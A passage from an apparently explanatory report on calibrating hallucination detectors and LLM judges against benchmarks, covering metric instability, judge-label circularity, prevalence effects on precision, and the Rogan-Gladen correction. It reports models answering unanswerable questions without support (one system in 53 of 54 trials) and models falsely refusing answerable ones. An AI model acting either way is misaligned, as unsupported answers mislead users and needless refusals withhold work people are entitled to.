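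The same rule can also label a false claim as supported. "Either party can end the agreement on 30 days' notice" might score 0.95 against page 12 and 0.05 against page 38. The pipeline keeps the 0.95 and discards the 0.05, which was the evidence of a contradiction.

Mujahid's team measured how snippet size affects scores, using science-fiction stories (5,200 tokens on average), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (14,357) and sets of computer science papers (16,341). Widening the snippets from one sentence to five raised the average score that AlignScore, an entailment-based metric, gave the legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. The summaries hadn't changed, but with a threshold of 0.5, a summary with the average score would have gone from being labeled hallucinated to being labeled clean. The average score from SummaC-Conv, another entailment-based metric, rose only from 0.33 to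 0.34.

Another metric, MiniCheck, accepts 32,000 tokens, enough for a whole story. On the expert-written story summaries, it averaged 0.19 with five-sentence snippets and 0.56 in a separate set of results that apparently used the full text. If so, most of the support that MiniCheck could detect was outside the snippets. A low score from a pipeline may therefore reflect poor retrieval rather than an unfaithful summary.

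The team's main experiment stress-tested six metrics. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its faithfulness: paraphrasing it, simplifying the sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, condensing it, rephrasing statements as equivalent negatives, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should give nearly the same score before and after. These are the average scores for the legal summaries under four of the edits.

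| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores were steady until the summaries contained negatives, then fell by more than half. They also fell sharply on the stories and the scientific papers. Nobody checked the rewritten summaries, and a language model can easily reverse a meaning while adding negatives, so part of the drop may reflect real errors in the summaries. Contracts are full of negatives such as "neither party is liable" and "may not assign", so the effect is still worth testing on real clauses.

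The experiment measures stability, not accuracy, because the summaries have no hallucination labels. A metric that gave every summary a score of 0.8 would pass the stress test but detect no hallucinations. Still, instability alone can make a threshold unreliable. If a firm tells its assistant to write more concisely, AlignScore's scores may drop by a tenth even though the summaries are no less faithful, and the number of alarms will rise.

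### A detector calibrated on a judge's labels

If the contract firm labels its calibration set with a judge and then chooses the threshold at which its detector best matches those labels, it tunes the detector to agree with the judge, so the judge's mistakes count as correct answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the 320 FACTS responses show how misleading this can be. Suppose one hypothetical detector copies all of Gemini's verdicts and another always agrees with the human annotators.

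| Detector | Scored against Gemini's labels | Scored against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Gemini | Sensitivity 100%, false-positive rate 0% | Sensitivity 49%, false-positive rate 17% |
| Agrees with the annotators | Sensitivity 44%, false-positive rate 14% | Sensitivity 100%, false-positive rate 0% |

A firm that had only Gemini's labels would choose the copy and reject the better detector. More labels from Gemini wouldn't help, because even 100,000 would only measure agreement with Gemini more precisely. The prompted detector in Chen's TRIVIA+ experiment looked almost perfect against the judge's labels for the same reason.

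The dependence can also be several steps long. Tamber's team reports that the training data for HHEM-2.1-Open included the RAGTruth training set. If the annotators missed as many hallucinations there as in the test set, HHEM may have learned to miss similar ones. MiniCheck learned partly from hallucinated examples that GPT-4 wrote. When a firm uses either model as a judge, its own detector inherits whatever the judge learned from its training data.

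Using a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution, but it gives less independence than it might seem. In Valjakka's study, the OpenAI and Anthropic judges with factual-correctness prompts had kappas of 0.72 to 0.88 with one another. Their average kappas with the human annotator, using the second prompt, were only 0.65 to 0.75. Some of that difference may come from the annotator's errors, but it also suggests that the judges share mistakes, which count as agreement when the judges are compared with each other. To find these mistakes, the firm needs some labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. It can then correct a measured hallucination rate for the judge's errors, or combine a few human labels with many from the judge.

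## How benchmark items differ from what deployed systems receive

A benchmark with perfect labels can still represent a firm's traffic poorly. Its responses may contain more errors or different ones, answer tidier requests about shorter documents, or come from models the firm doesn't use. Benchmark makers usually have good reasons for these design choices, but the resulting differences still affect calibration.

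### How selection sets prevalence

When a model rarely hallucinates, annotators spend most of their time confirming that responses are fine. Chen and colleagues reduced this work for TRIVIA+ with a filter. They put questions from five older datasets to a large commercial model and compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer using ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. They kept the questions whose answers scored below 0.1 out of 1, expecting answers unlike the reference to be wrong more often. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions. In the finished benchmark, 35% of responses (1,123 of 3,224) are hallucinated.

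The filter doesn't change any response, so the hallucinations are still organic, but the 35% depends on where the team put the cut-off. Of the responses that scored below 0.01, 37% were hallucinated, compared with only 20% of those that scored between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper gives no rate for unfiltered responses, so readers can't calculate the prevalence in ordinary use. The 35% also depends on the choice of datasets. Half of the responses to questions from DROP, a dataset that often requires counting or arithmetic, are hallucinated, and DROP supplies 42% of the benchmark. Without it, prevalence would be 24%.

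Chen's team acknowledges that the filter may leave out subtle errors. A response that gives 90 days' notice instead of 30 shares almost all its words with the correct one, so the filter would probably remove it. The AUROC of three detectors differed by at most 0.05 between the two ROUGE groups, which the team took as a sign that the filter doesn't favour easy cases. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how well detectors catch the errors that were filtered out.

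Other teams select for errors more directly. When Tamber and colleagues added RAGTruth's prompts to their FaithJudge leaderboard, they kept only the sources for which at least one of the six original models had a labeled hallucination. Cho and colleagues included one faithful example in K-FinHallu for each hallucinated one, which sets the prevalence of hallucinations at exactly 50%.

An unrealistic prevalence of hallucinations is the easiest of these differences to correct for. A detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate carry over to deployment as long as the benchmark's hallucinated and clean responses each resemble their counterparts there. The other differences are harder to correct for because they break that condition.

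### The errors a deployed assistant made

Cho's team compared K-FinHallu's planted errors with errors that arose naturally, drawn from two sources. For one comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote new responses for the benchmark's 404 faithful examples. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and a keyword search identified refusals. GPT-4o made content errors (contradictions, unsupported additions and irrelevant answers) in 14 responses, or 3.5%, and Gemini made them in 21, or 5.2%.

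The other source was an internal field test of a deployed financial assistant. Human assessors read 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as errors, a broad category that included outdated reference documents, answers that needed trimming and mishandled attempts to manipulate the assistant. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimated prevalence is the share flagged multiplied by the share confirmed:

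(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 0.424 × 0.516 = 0.219, or 21.9%.

This calculation assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of all 960, although the paper doesn't describe how the experts chose them. If none of the other 526 contained hallucinations, prevalence would be 9.9%, and if all of them did, it would be 33.1%. The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations. If the assessors had missed a hallucination in 5% of those, the estimate would rise to about 25%.

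It would be easy to conclude that deployment multiplies hallucinations by four or more. But the 21.9% also includes false refusals and false acceptances (answers given when the passages lack the evidence), which the 3.5% and 5.2% leave out. Putting the figures on the same basis changes the picture:

| Source of responses | Content errors only | All five types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 53% |
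| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17% |
| Deployed assistant (estimated) | 14.5% | 21.9% |

When all types are counted, the deployed assistant falls between the two models. Even these figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers selected the passages given to the two models and always included the right one for answerable questions, while a deployed assistant depends on what its search finds. The questions, the language model and the human or automated labellers also differed. The comparison shows how much a prevalence figure depends on what it includes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deployment.

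The mix of errors varied even more. Each column below gives the percentage of hallucinations that belong to each type.

| Type of error | K-FinHallu (404 planted) | GPT-4o (214) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (68) | Deployed assistant (224) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 39% | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Unsupported addition | 19% | 2% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant answer | 19% | under 1% | 3% | 9% |
| False refusal | 13% | 87% | 4% | 5% |
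| False acceptance | 10% | 7% | 65% | 29% |

The benchmark and the deployed assistant also differ in ways that these broad types don't show. K-FinHallu plants contradictions in four ways, one of which is changing a qualifier such as "only". Only one of the deployed assistant's 224 hallucinations was a changed qualifier, while 73 were invented details.

A different mix matters for calibration if a detector catches some types more often than others. Its overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

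sensitivity = sum over types of (share of hallucinations of that type × sensitivity for that type).

GPT-5, acting as a detector, caught 77.5% of K-FinHallu's planted errors. Reweighting its published results by the deployed assistant's mix of error types gives 76%, so the benchmark's mix barely affects the estimate. For kanana-2-30b, an open Korean model, the same calculation raises the share caught from 87% to 92%. But kanana caught only about 37% of the false refusals, so with GPT-4o's mix the share would fall to 44%. It was a poor detector in any case, flagging about 80% of the clean examples. These calculations assume that naturally occurring errors of each type are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is often untrue.

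### What people ask

Benchmark questions also tend to be longer and more carefully phrased than real ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared two sets of questions for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. For the first, they used Google's Gemini Notebook with its default settings to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For the second, they surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know and kept 322 questions from 89 people.

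The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" They also asked about a narrower range of topics. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' set, and the generator produced none. The top three pages in each set accounted for 44% of the student questions that the researchers could match to a page and 15% of the generated questions.

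The researchers couldn't match 157 (49%) of the students' questions to a single static source. Some depended on the student's own circumstances, some needed live data, and others were too vague. A good assistant could still handle some of these by asking what the student meant or pointing to the live timetable. The generated set couldn't test those responses because every question in it had a source.

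Kucia and Gawlik then measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five search results. Three search configurations scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on the generated questions and between 0.53 and 0.55 on the 165 student questions with a known source. The difference in set size doesn't explain the drop, because the best configuration never scored below 0.82 across 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions. On the student questions, no configuration beat the 0.545 that would come from always returning the five most requested pages.

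The paper also claims that the ranking of the configurations reverses on the students' questions. It bases this on the configuration that did best on generated questions, which scored 0.527 on the students' questions, against 0.545 for a faster alternative. That is a difference of three questions out of 165, so the two are effectively tied. The faster one is still the better choice because it takes 1.6 seconds per question instead of 2.7.

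This experiment measured search, not model answers, so it gives no hallucination rate for either set. Search matters here because an assistant that receives the wrong page has to refuse or answer without support. The survey also only approximates real traffic. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, each student wrote several questions and may have tired, and another question generator might have written shorter questions. The gap in length may therefore be smaller in practice, although fatigue is a less obvious explanation for why the questions concentrated on a few pages.

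### Which documents get in

Many benchmarks use documents much shorter than a contract, as the earlier comparison of lengths showed. In Vectara's original leaderboard, an extreme case, half of the articles had no more than about 217 words and a quarter had no more than 42, according to Tamber's team. Vectara also left out articles with objectionable content, because models might refuse to summarise them. A law firm that handles assault cases can't leave such documents out, and its assistant may refuse to summarise them or may soften the details.

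A document's format can cause errors. RAGTruth's business descriptions come from structured records with fields such as parking and outdoor seating. Some fields are empty, and some models treated an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues labelled this a hallucination but tagged it so that others could treat it differently. They also attribute many other errors to inconsistent handling of these records. Part of the 69% hallucination rate for business descriptions therefore comes from a kind of document that a contract assistant may never receive.

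The share of answers that contain a hallucination can change between sets of documents even when the assistant stays the same. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a system that used GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 20.1% of its answers on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but in only 8.3% on CIVIL, another legal question set. Its hallucination rates per claim were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%, so differences in the number of claims per answer, or in how the errors clustered, could explain the gap. A firm that used one set to estimate the answer-level rate on the other would be off by a factor of more than two.

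### Questions the documents can't answer

The share of unanswerable questions can affect how often an assistant hallucinates more than any other feature of the requests, depending on how the assistant handles such questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial systems on questions whose answers weren't in their document collections. In 54 trials each, Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's system 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The study appears to be linked to one of the vendors, so its ranking needs independent confirmation, but the size of the gap is still informative.

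Suppose a share *u* of requests is unanswerable, an assistant answers a fraction *a* of those without support, and it hallucinates in a fraction *e* of its responses to the rest. Then:

prevalence = *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *e*.

The table uses the study's figures for *a* and an assumed *e* of 2%.

| Share of requests that are unanswerable | Answers 53 of 54 | Answers 9 of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
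| 10% | 12% | 3% |
| 30% | 31% | 6% |

On a benchmark with no unanswerable questions, such as FACTS Grounding, the two assistants would look identical. K-FinHallu does include unanswerable examples, which Cho and colleagues say make up 9.7% of the benchmark, though their results tables imply about 11%. The same tables imply that 52 of the 404 examples given to GPT-4o and Gemini were unanswerable. Gemini apparently answered 44 of them and GPT-4o answered 14.

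Responses to unanswerable questions pose a different problem for a detector, which has to recognise that none of the passages contains the evidence. A firm that calibrates only on answerable questions therefore hasn't measured how often its detector catches what may be its assistant's most common error.

### Which models wrote the responses

The six 2023 models behind RAGTruth have very different hallucination rates. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives these rates for the question-answering part of the dataset:

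| Model | Responses | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 961 | 4.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 930 | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 982 | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 984 | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 939 | 40.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 971 | 51.2% |
| All six | 5,767 | 29.6% |

The overall rate of 29.6% is far from the rate for either GPT model. Llama-2 and Mistral wrote about 93% of the hallucinated answers, so a firm whose assistant resembles GPT-4 would be calibrating mostly on the mistakes of much weaker models. It could keep only GPT-4's responses, but these include just 42 hallucinated answers. If a detector caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about plus or minus 12 points. Even GPT-4's rate depends on the task. By Niu's counts, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of its business descriptions.

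Pooling answers from several models can also make a detector look better than it is. A program could ignore the source, recognise which of the six models wrote an answer, and use that model's average hallucination rate as the answer's score. Based on the published counts, it would have an AUROC of 0.72 on RAGTruth's questions. In a firm with one assistant, it would give every response the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.50. A real detector may pick up some of this signal by accident, for example from the length or style of an answer. Researchers can check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for each model's responses.

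A signal that works for one model may also fail for another. *Evidence Graph Consistency* scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Faithful answers scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones for the three Llama-2 models, but slightly lower for Mistral and the two GPT models. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got the top score because its phrasing closely followed the passages. The evidence for the reversal is weak because the test set has only about 11 hallucinated answers from GPT-3.5 and 6 from GPT-4. But better models could plausibly make mistakes that look more like their sources.

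Other evidence also suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, on text from several models. Every probe worked better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models state true facts that the model behind the probe doesn't know. This problem concerns factual knowledge, so a detector that has the source document may be less affected.

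Benchmarks become outdated as models improve. Llama-2-70B hallucinated in 47% of its RAGTruth responses. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a leaderboard that combines prompts from RAGTruth and FaithBench. People labeled the Llama-2 responses and an automated judge labeled the Llama 3.3 responses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The newer Llama probably does hallucinate less, because the leaderboard had dropped the RAGTruth sources that caused no errors, which should have raised its rates. Those newer models are now a year or more old. New responses to the old prompts would bring a benchmark up to date, but somebody would have to label them.

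### Stress tests and samples

Many benchmark makers would say they never meant to reproduce what deployed systems receive. Vectara designed its new leaderboard "to push the limits of even the most advanced models". Cho and colleagues call K-FinHallu a controlled stress test. Kucia and Gawlik recommend generated questions for checking that a system can find material throughout a collection, including pages that few people ask about.

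At Gemini's natural rate of 5.2%, Cho's team would have needed nearly 7,800 responses to collect 404 content errors, which is a good defence of the benchmarks.

A benchmark whose makers deliberately chose examples unlike deployed traffic can still show which of two models performs better, but it isn't suitable for setting a threshold or predicting next month's errors. Those uses require the benchmark to resemble the traffic.

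A firm can check for some of the differences before it labels anything. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users and comparing their length, topics, sources and answerability with those of the generated questions. If half of 100 user questions can't be matched to a document, that estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a benchmark without any such questions is unsuitable.

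## Thresholds and error rates when hallucinations become rarer or responses longer

On its benchmark sample, the contract firm's detector caught 80% of the hallucinated responses and flagged 10% of the clean ones. Even if both rates hold on the firm's own contracts, the share of flagged responses that contain hallucinations can be very different, because the firm's assistant may hallucinate less often than the models behind the benchmark or write longer summaries.

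### What a flag is worth at different prevalences

Call the prevalence π, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* responses, *N*π contain a hallucination, and the detector flags *N*π*s* of them. The other *N*(1 − π) are clean, and the detector flags *N*(1 − π)*f* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision:

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

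The table applies this to 1,000 responses with *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10. The two lower prevalences come from Cho and colleagues. They estimated 21.9% for the deployed financial assistant, and 4.3% is the rate of content errors in the responses of GPT-4o and Gemini combined.

| Prevalence | Hallucinated responses flagged | Clean responses flagged | Precision | Hallucinated share of unflagged responses |
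|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 21.9% | 175 | 78 | 69% | 6% |
| 4.3% | 34 | 96 | 26% | 1% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. But at 4.3%, the lawyers would find nothing wrong in three of every four flagged summaries they checked, and they might reasonably start ignoring the flags. The last column improves as hallucinations get rarer, so an unflagged summary is safer to rely on.

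Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how badly precision carries over in a case that has nothing to do with language models. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures and treated each one as an economic announcement. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
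| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18% |

Averaging the top two precisions would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the business days, while the formula predicted 17.7%. The comparison slightly favors the formula because the researchers used the detector's actual sensitivity on the business days, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. With the 90% sensitivity from the Fed calendar, the formula would have predicted about 23%, still much closer to the actual precision.

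Every date on the Fed calendar had an announcement, so the calendar gave no information about false positives. A hallucination benchmark that selects for errors gives some, but less than an unselected sample would, because fewer of its responses contain no errors.

Prevalence also changes which threshold a firm should choose. These are the F1 scores for three thresholds from the firm's invented table:

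| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 20% | F1 at 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

A firm that wants the highest F1 would choose a threshold of 0.6 at 20% prevalence and 0.8 at 4.3%. A firm that tolerates false alarms on at most 5% of clean responses would choose 0.8 at both prevalences, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only from clean responses. The second rule is therefore safer to carry over from a benchmark, provided the benchmark's clean responses receive scores similar to those of the firm's own. Conformal thresholds, which come with a formal guarantee, need an assumption of this kind too. But the second rule doesn't guarantee good precision. At 4.3% prevalence, a threshold of 0.8 produces about 45 flags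 per 1,000 responses, of which only about 22 are correct.

### Correcting a probability

If the firm has converted its detector's scores into probabilities, those also depend on the benchmark's prevalence. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a response with a given score is hallucinated:

P(hallucinated | score) / P(clean | score) = [P(score | hallucinated) / P(score | clean)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The fraction in the first brackets, called the likelihood ratio, doesn't contain the prevalence. If it stays the same when the prevalence changes from π₀ on the benchmark to π₁ in traffic, then

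new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

On a benchmark where half the responses are hallucinated, a calibrated score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 that a response is hallucinated. The benchmark's prevalence odds are 1. At a prevalence of 4.3%, the prevalence odds are 0.043 / 0.957 = 0.045, so the same score corresponds to odds of 9 × 0.045 = 0.40, which is a probability of 0.40 / 1.40, or about 0.29. At a prevalence of 21.9%, the probability would be 0.72. At 4.3%, a response would need a benchmark probability of about 0.995 to have a 90% chance of being hallucinated.

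The correction needs an estimate of π₁, which the firm may not have. It also goes wrong if the mix of error types changes, because the likelihood ratio then changes too. Suppose half the errors in the balanced benchmark are wrong figures and half are invented clauses, and that 30% of the wrong figures, 6% of the invented clauses and 2% of the clean responses get a score of about 0.9. Overall, 18% of the hallucinated responses get that score, nine times the share of clean ones, so the probability of 0.90 is right for the benchmark.

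Suppose that prevalence in the firm's traffic is 4.3% and nine in ten errors are invented clauses. Only 8.4% of hallucinated responses then get the score, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.2 and the true probability is 16%. The odds correction still gives 29%, which is too high. If nine in ten errors were wrong figures instead, the true probability would be 38%, and the correction would be too low. The errors of Cho's deployed assistant differed from the benchmark's roughly as in the first case, with more unsupported additions and fewer contradictions.

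A detector's false-positive rate can also change when the mix of clean responses shifts. GPT-5, acting as a detector, flagged 44 of K-FinHallu's 404 clean examples, a false-positive rate of 11%. When Cho and colleagues asked it to name the type of error, it called 29 clean examples false refusals. These were almost certainly correct refusals, of which the benchmark has about 52. That implies a false-positive rate of about 56% on correct refusals and 4% on ordinary answers. At those rates, GPT-5 would flag about 4% of the clean responses from an assistant that never had to refuse, but about 20% if 30% of the clean responses were correct refusals.

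### Longer responses have more chances to trigger an alarm

Many detectors score each sentence separately and flag the whole response if any sentence scores above the threshold. Small error rates per sentence then add up, as they did with annotators' sentence labels. If the detector wrongly flags each clean sentence with probability *f*, and these mistakes are independent, then for a clean response of *n* sentences

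P(flag a clean response) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a false-positive rate per sentence of *f* = 0.02, the detector flags 10% of clean five-sentence responses and 64% of clean 50-sentence ones. To flag only 10% of the clean 50-sentence responses, the firm would have to cut *f* to about 0.002. A threshold tuned on short answers could therefore be nearly useless for summaries of long contracts.

Sensitivity also rises with length, but only because the detector has more correct sentences to flag by mistake. Suppose a response contains one wrong sentence, which the detector catches 60% of the time. It flags the response 63% of the time if there are five sentences and 85% of the time if there are 50. A lawyer who looked only at the highlighted sentence would often be checking a correct one.

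Precision can fall or rise as responses get longer, depending on whether longer responses also contain more errors. If 20% of responses have one wrong sentence whatever their length, precision falls from 62% at five sentences to 25% at 50. If every sentence instead has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the share of responses with an error rises from 5% to 39% over the same range, and precision rises from 25% to 47%. The detector would then flag 73% of the 50-sentence responses, so the lawyers would still have to read most of the summaries.

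A detector's errors on sentences in the same response aren't independent. For example, it may misread a contract's defined terms and raise several false alarms in one summary. For the same average false-positive rate per sentence, this clustering lowers the share of clean responses flagged, because a single false alarm is enough to flag a response. Suppose the rate is 0.5% in nine out of ten responses and 15.5% in the tenth. The average is still 2%, but the detector now flags 8% of clean five-sentence responses and 30% of clean 50-sentence ones.

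The clustered and independent cases give almost the same rate on short responses (8% and 10%) but differ by a factor of two on long ones. In principle, the rate for 50-sentence responses could be anywhere from 2%, if false alarms always occurred together, to 100%, if no response had more than one. A firm can't work out the rate for long summaries from a sentence-level figure, so it needs to measure it on clean summaries of that length.

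A detector's scores might also depend on response length. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested this on RAGTruth with a detector that scores each response as a whole. Ranking responses by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when it was measured only among responses of similar length, so little of its performance depended on length. But the longest input in the test had only about 2,700 tokens, or four pages, so the result may not hold for a 40-page contract.

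### Estimating prevalence from the share of flagged responses

A firm may want to know how many errors went out last month, not just which summaries to check. The share of responses its detector or judge flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical tests. Specificity, which I will write as *c*, is the share of clean responses that the judge leaves unflagged, so *c* = 1 − *f*. The share of all responses flagged, *r*, is

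*r* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives *r* = π(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*), so

π = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the month's summaries:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 9.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% |

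Reducing specificity from 0.95 to 0.92 cuts the estimate by more than half, whereas raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 changes it by less than two percentage points. Most responses are clean, so a small change in how the judge treats them produces many more or fewer flags. For small changes, an error in specificity moves the estimate (1 − π) / π times as far as an equal error in sensitivity, or 14 times at a prevalence (π) of 6.7%. A firm that borrows both figures from a benchmark should therefore worry most about how the judge behaves on clean responses.

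*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The paper takes the test's accuracy from another study, where the test correctly cleared 31 of 32 women without HIV, a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 women. One more false positive among them would have made the estimate about −1%.

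A negative estimate means that the flag rate is lower than false positives alone should produce, so at least one of the inputs is inaccurate. Negative estimates also occur with language-model judges. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were below zero. The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, because the estimate then can't be positive at any sensitivity, even if the judge is missing most of the errors. This happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge monitoring transaction agents.

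*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for judges because it stays unbiased when prevalence differs between the calibration set and later data. Several alternatives were biased in its simulation of that situation, including one that adds the average difference between human and judge labels. But the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity the same in both sets.

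That assumption can fail even when the questions stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's. It may have favoured its own model family, but Mistral Large, also as a judge, showed a similar gap (0.38 and 0.09). On maths questions, Gemma 4 scored about the same on both models' answers.

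The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, so a low value magnifies any error in the borrowed figures. In biology, applying one model's calibration to both models even reversed the apparent difference between them, with high confidence. A firm takes the same risk if it calibrates its judge on a benchmark model's responses and then applies the correction to its own assistant.

### When the detector itself gets worse

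The calculations for the firm's alarms assumed that the detector separates hallucinated from clean responses as well in traffic as on the benchmark. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for detectors that read a language model's hidden states. They trained or tuned several detectors on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a set of short questions about Wikipedia passages. Each language model answered the SQuAD questions, and Llama 3 70B judged its answers against the reference answers.

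The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B. ReDeEP estimates how much the model relies on the document rather than what it learned in training, and SAPLMA is the older hidden-state classifier from *PARALLAX*. The next two rows show results for standard classifiers trained on hidden states, and the last row is for a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to break those states into separate features.

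| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained and tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The three classifiers at the bottom learned to detect SQuAD's errors when trained on SQuAD, but not when trained on RAGTruth. ReDeEP's result is weaker evidence of failed transfer, because it did no better in the SQuAD results than in the transfer test. When trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, the three classifiers scored between 0.45 and 0.50.

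This is partly because the RAGTruth scores were inflated to begin with. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as clean. Although the rule ignores what the response says, its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.73 for ReDeEP. ReDeEP scored lower within each task than it did overall, with 0.40 on business descriptions, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries.

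A detector could easily learn this shortcut, because even a simple classifier could identify the business descriptions perfectly from the hidden states. The shortcut would not help a firm that only summarises contracts.

The study changes several things at once. SQuAD's answers are shorter, and its labels come from a judge instead of human annotators and measure agreement with a reference answer, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. The study covers only detectors that use hidden states, and the researchers acknowledge that newer detectors might do better.

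Some detectors have been tested on benchmarks they weren't trained on. *TriLens* (2026) trained its detector on each of four benchmarks and tested it on the other three, with an average AUROC of 0.85, against 0.68 for SAPLMA. Rathmayr and colleagues had a separate language model read the source and the response, and trained a classifier on that model's hidden states using RAGTruth. The classifier's four versions scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, but 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The high scores on questions may be partly because HaluEval's planted errors are easy to recognise. The weak scores on summaries are more worrying for the contract firm, especially since the RAGTruth training data includes summaries.

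Changing the assistant can also make a detector fail. In a pilot experiment for *CHORD* (2026), detectors trained on one model's hidden states fell to nearly random accuracy on another's. Rathmayr's approach avoids most of this problem because a single separate model reads every response. Leaving one of RAGTruth's six models out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

### Why a good AUROC can hide a bad threshold

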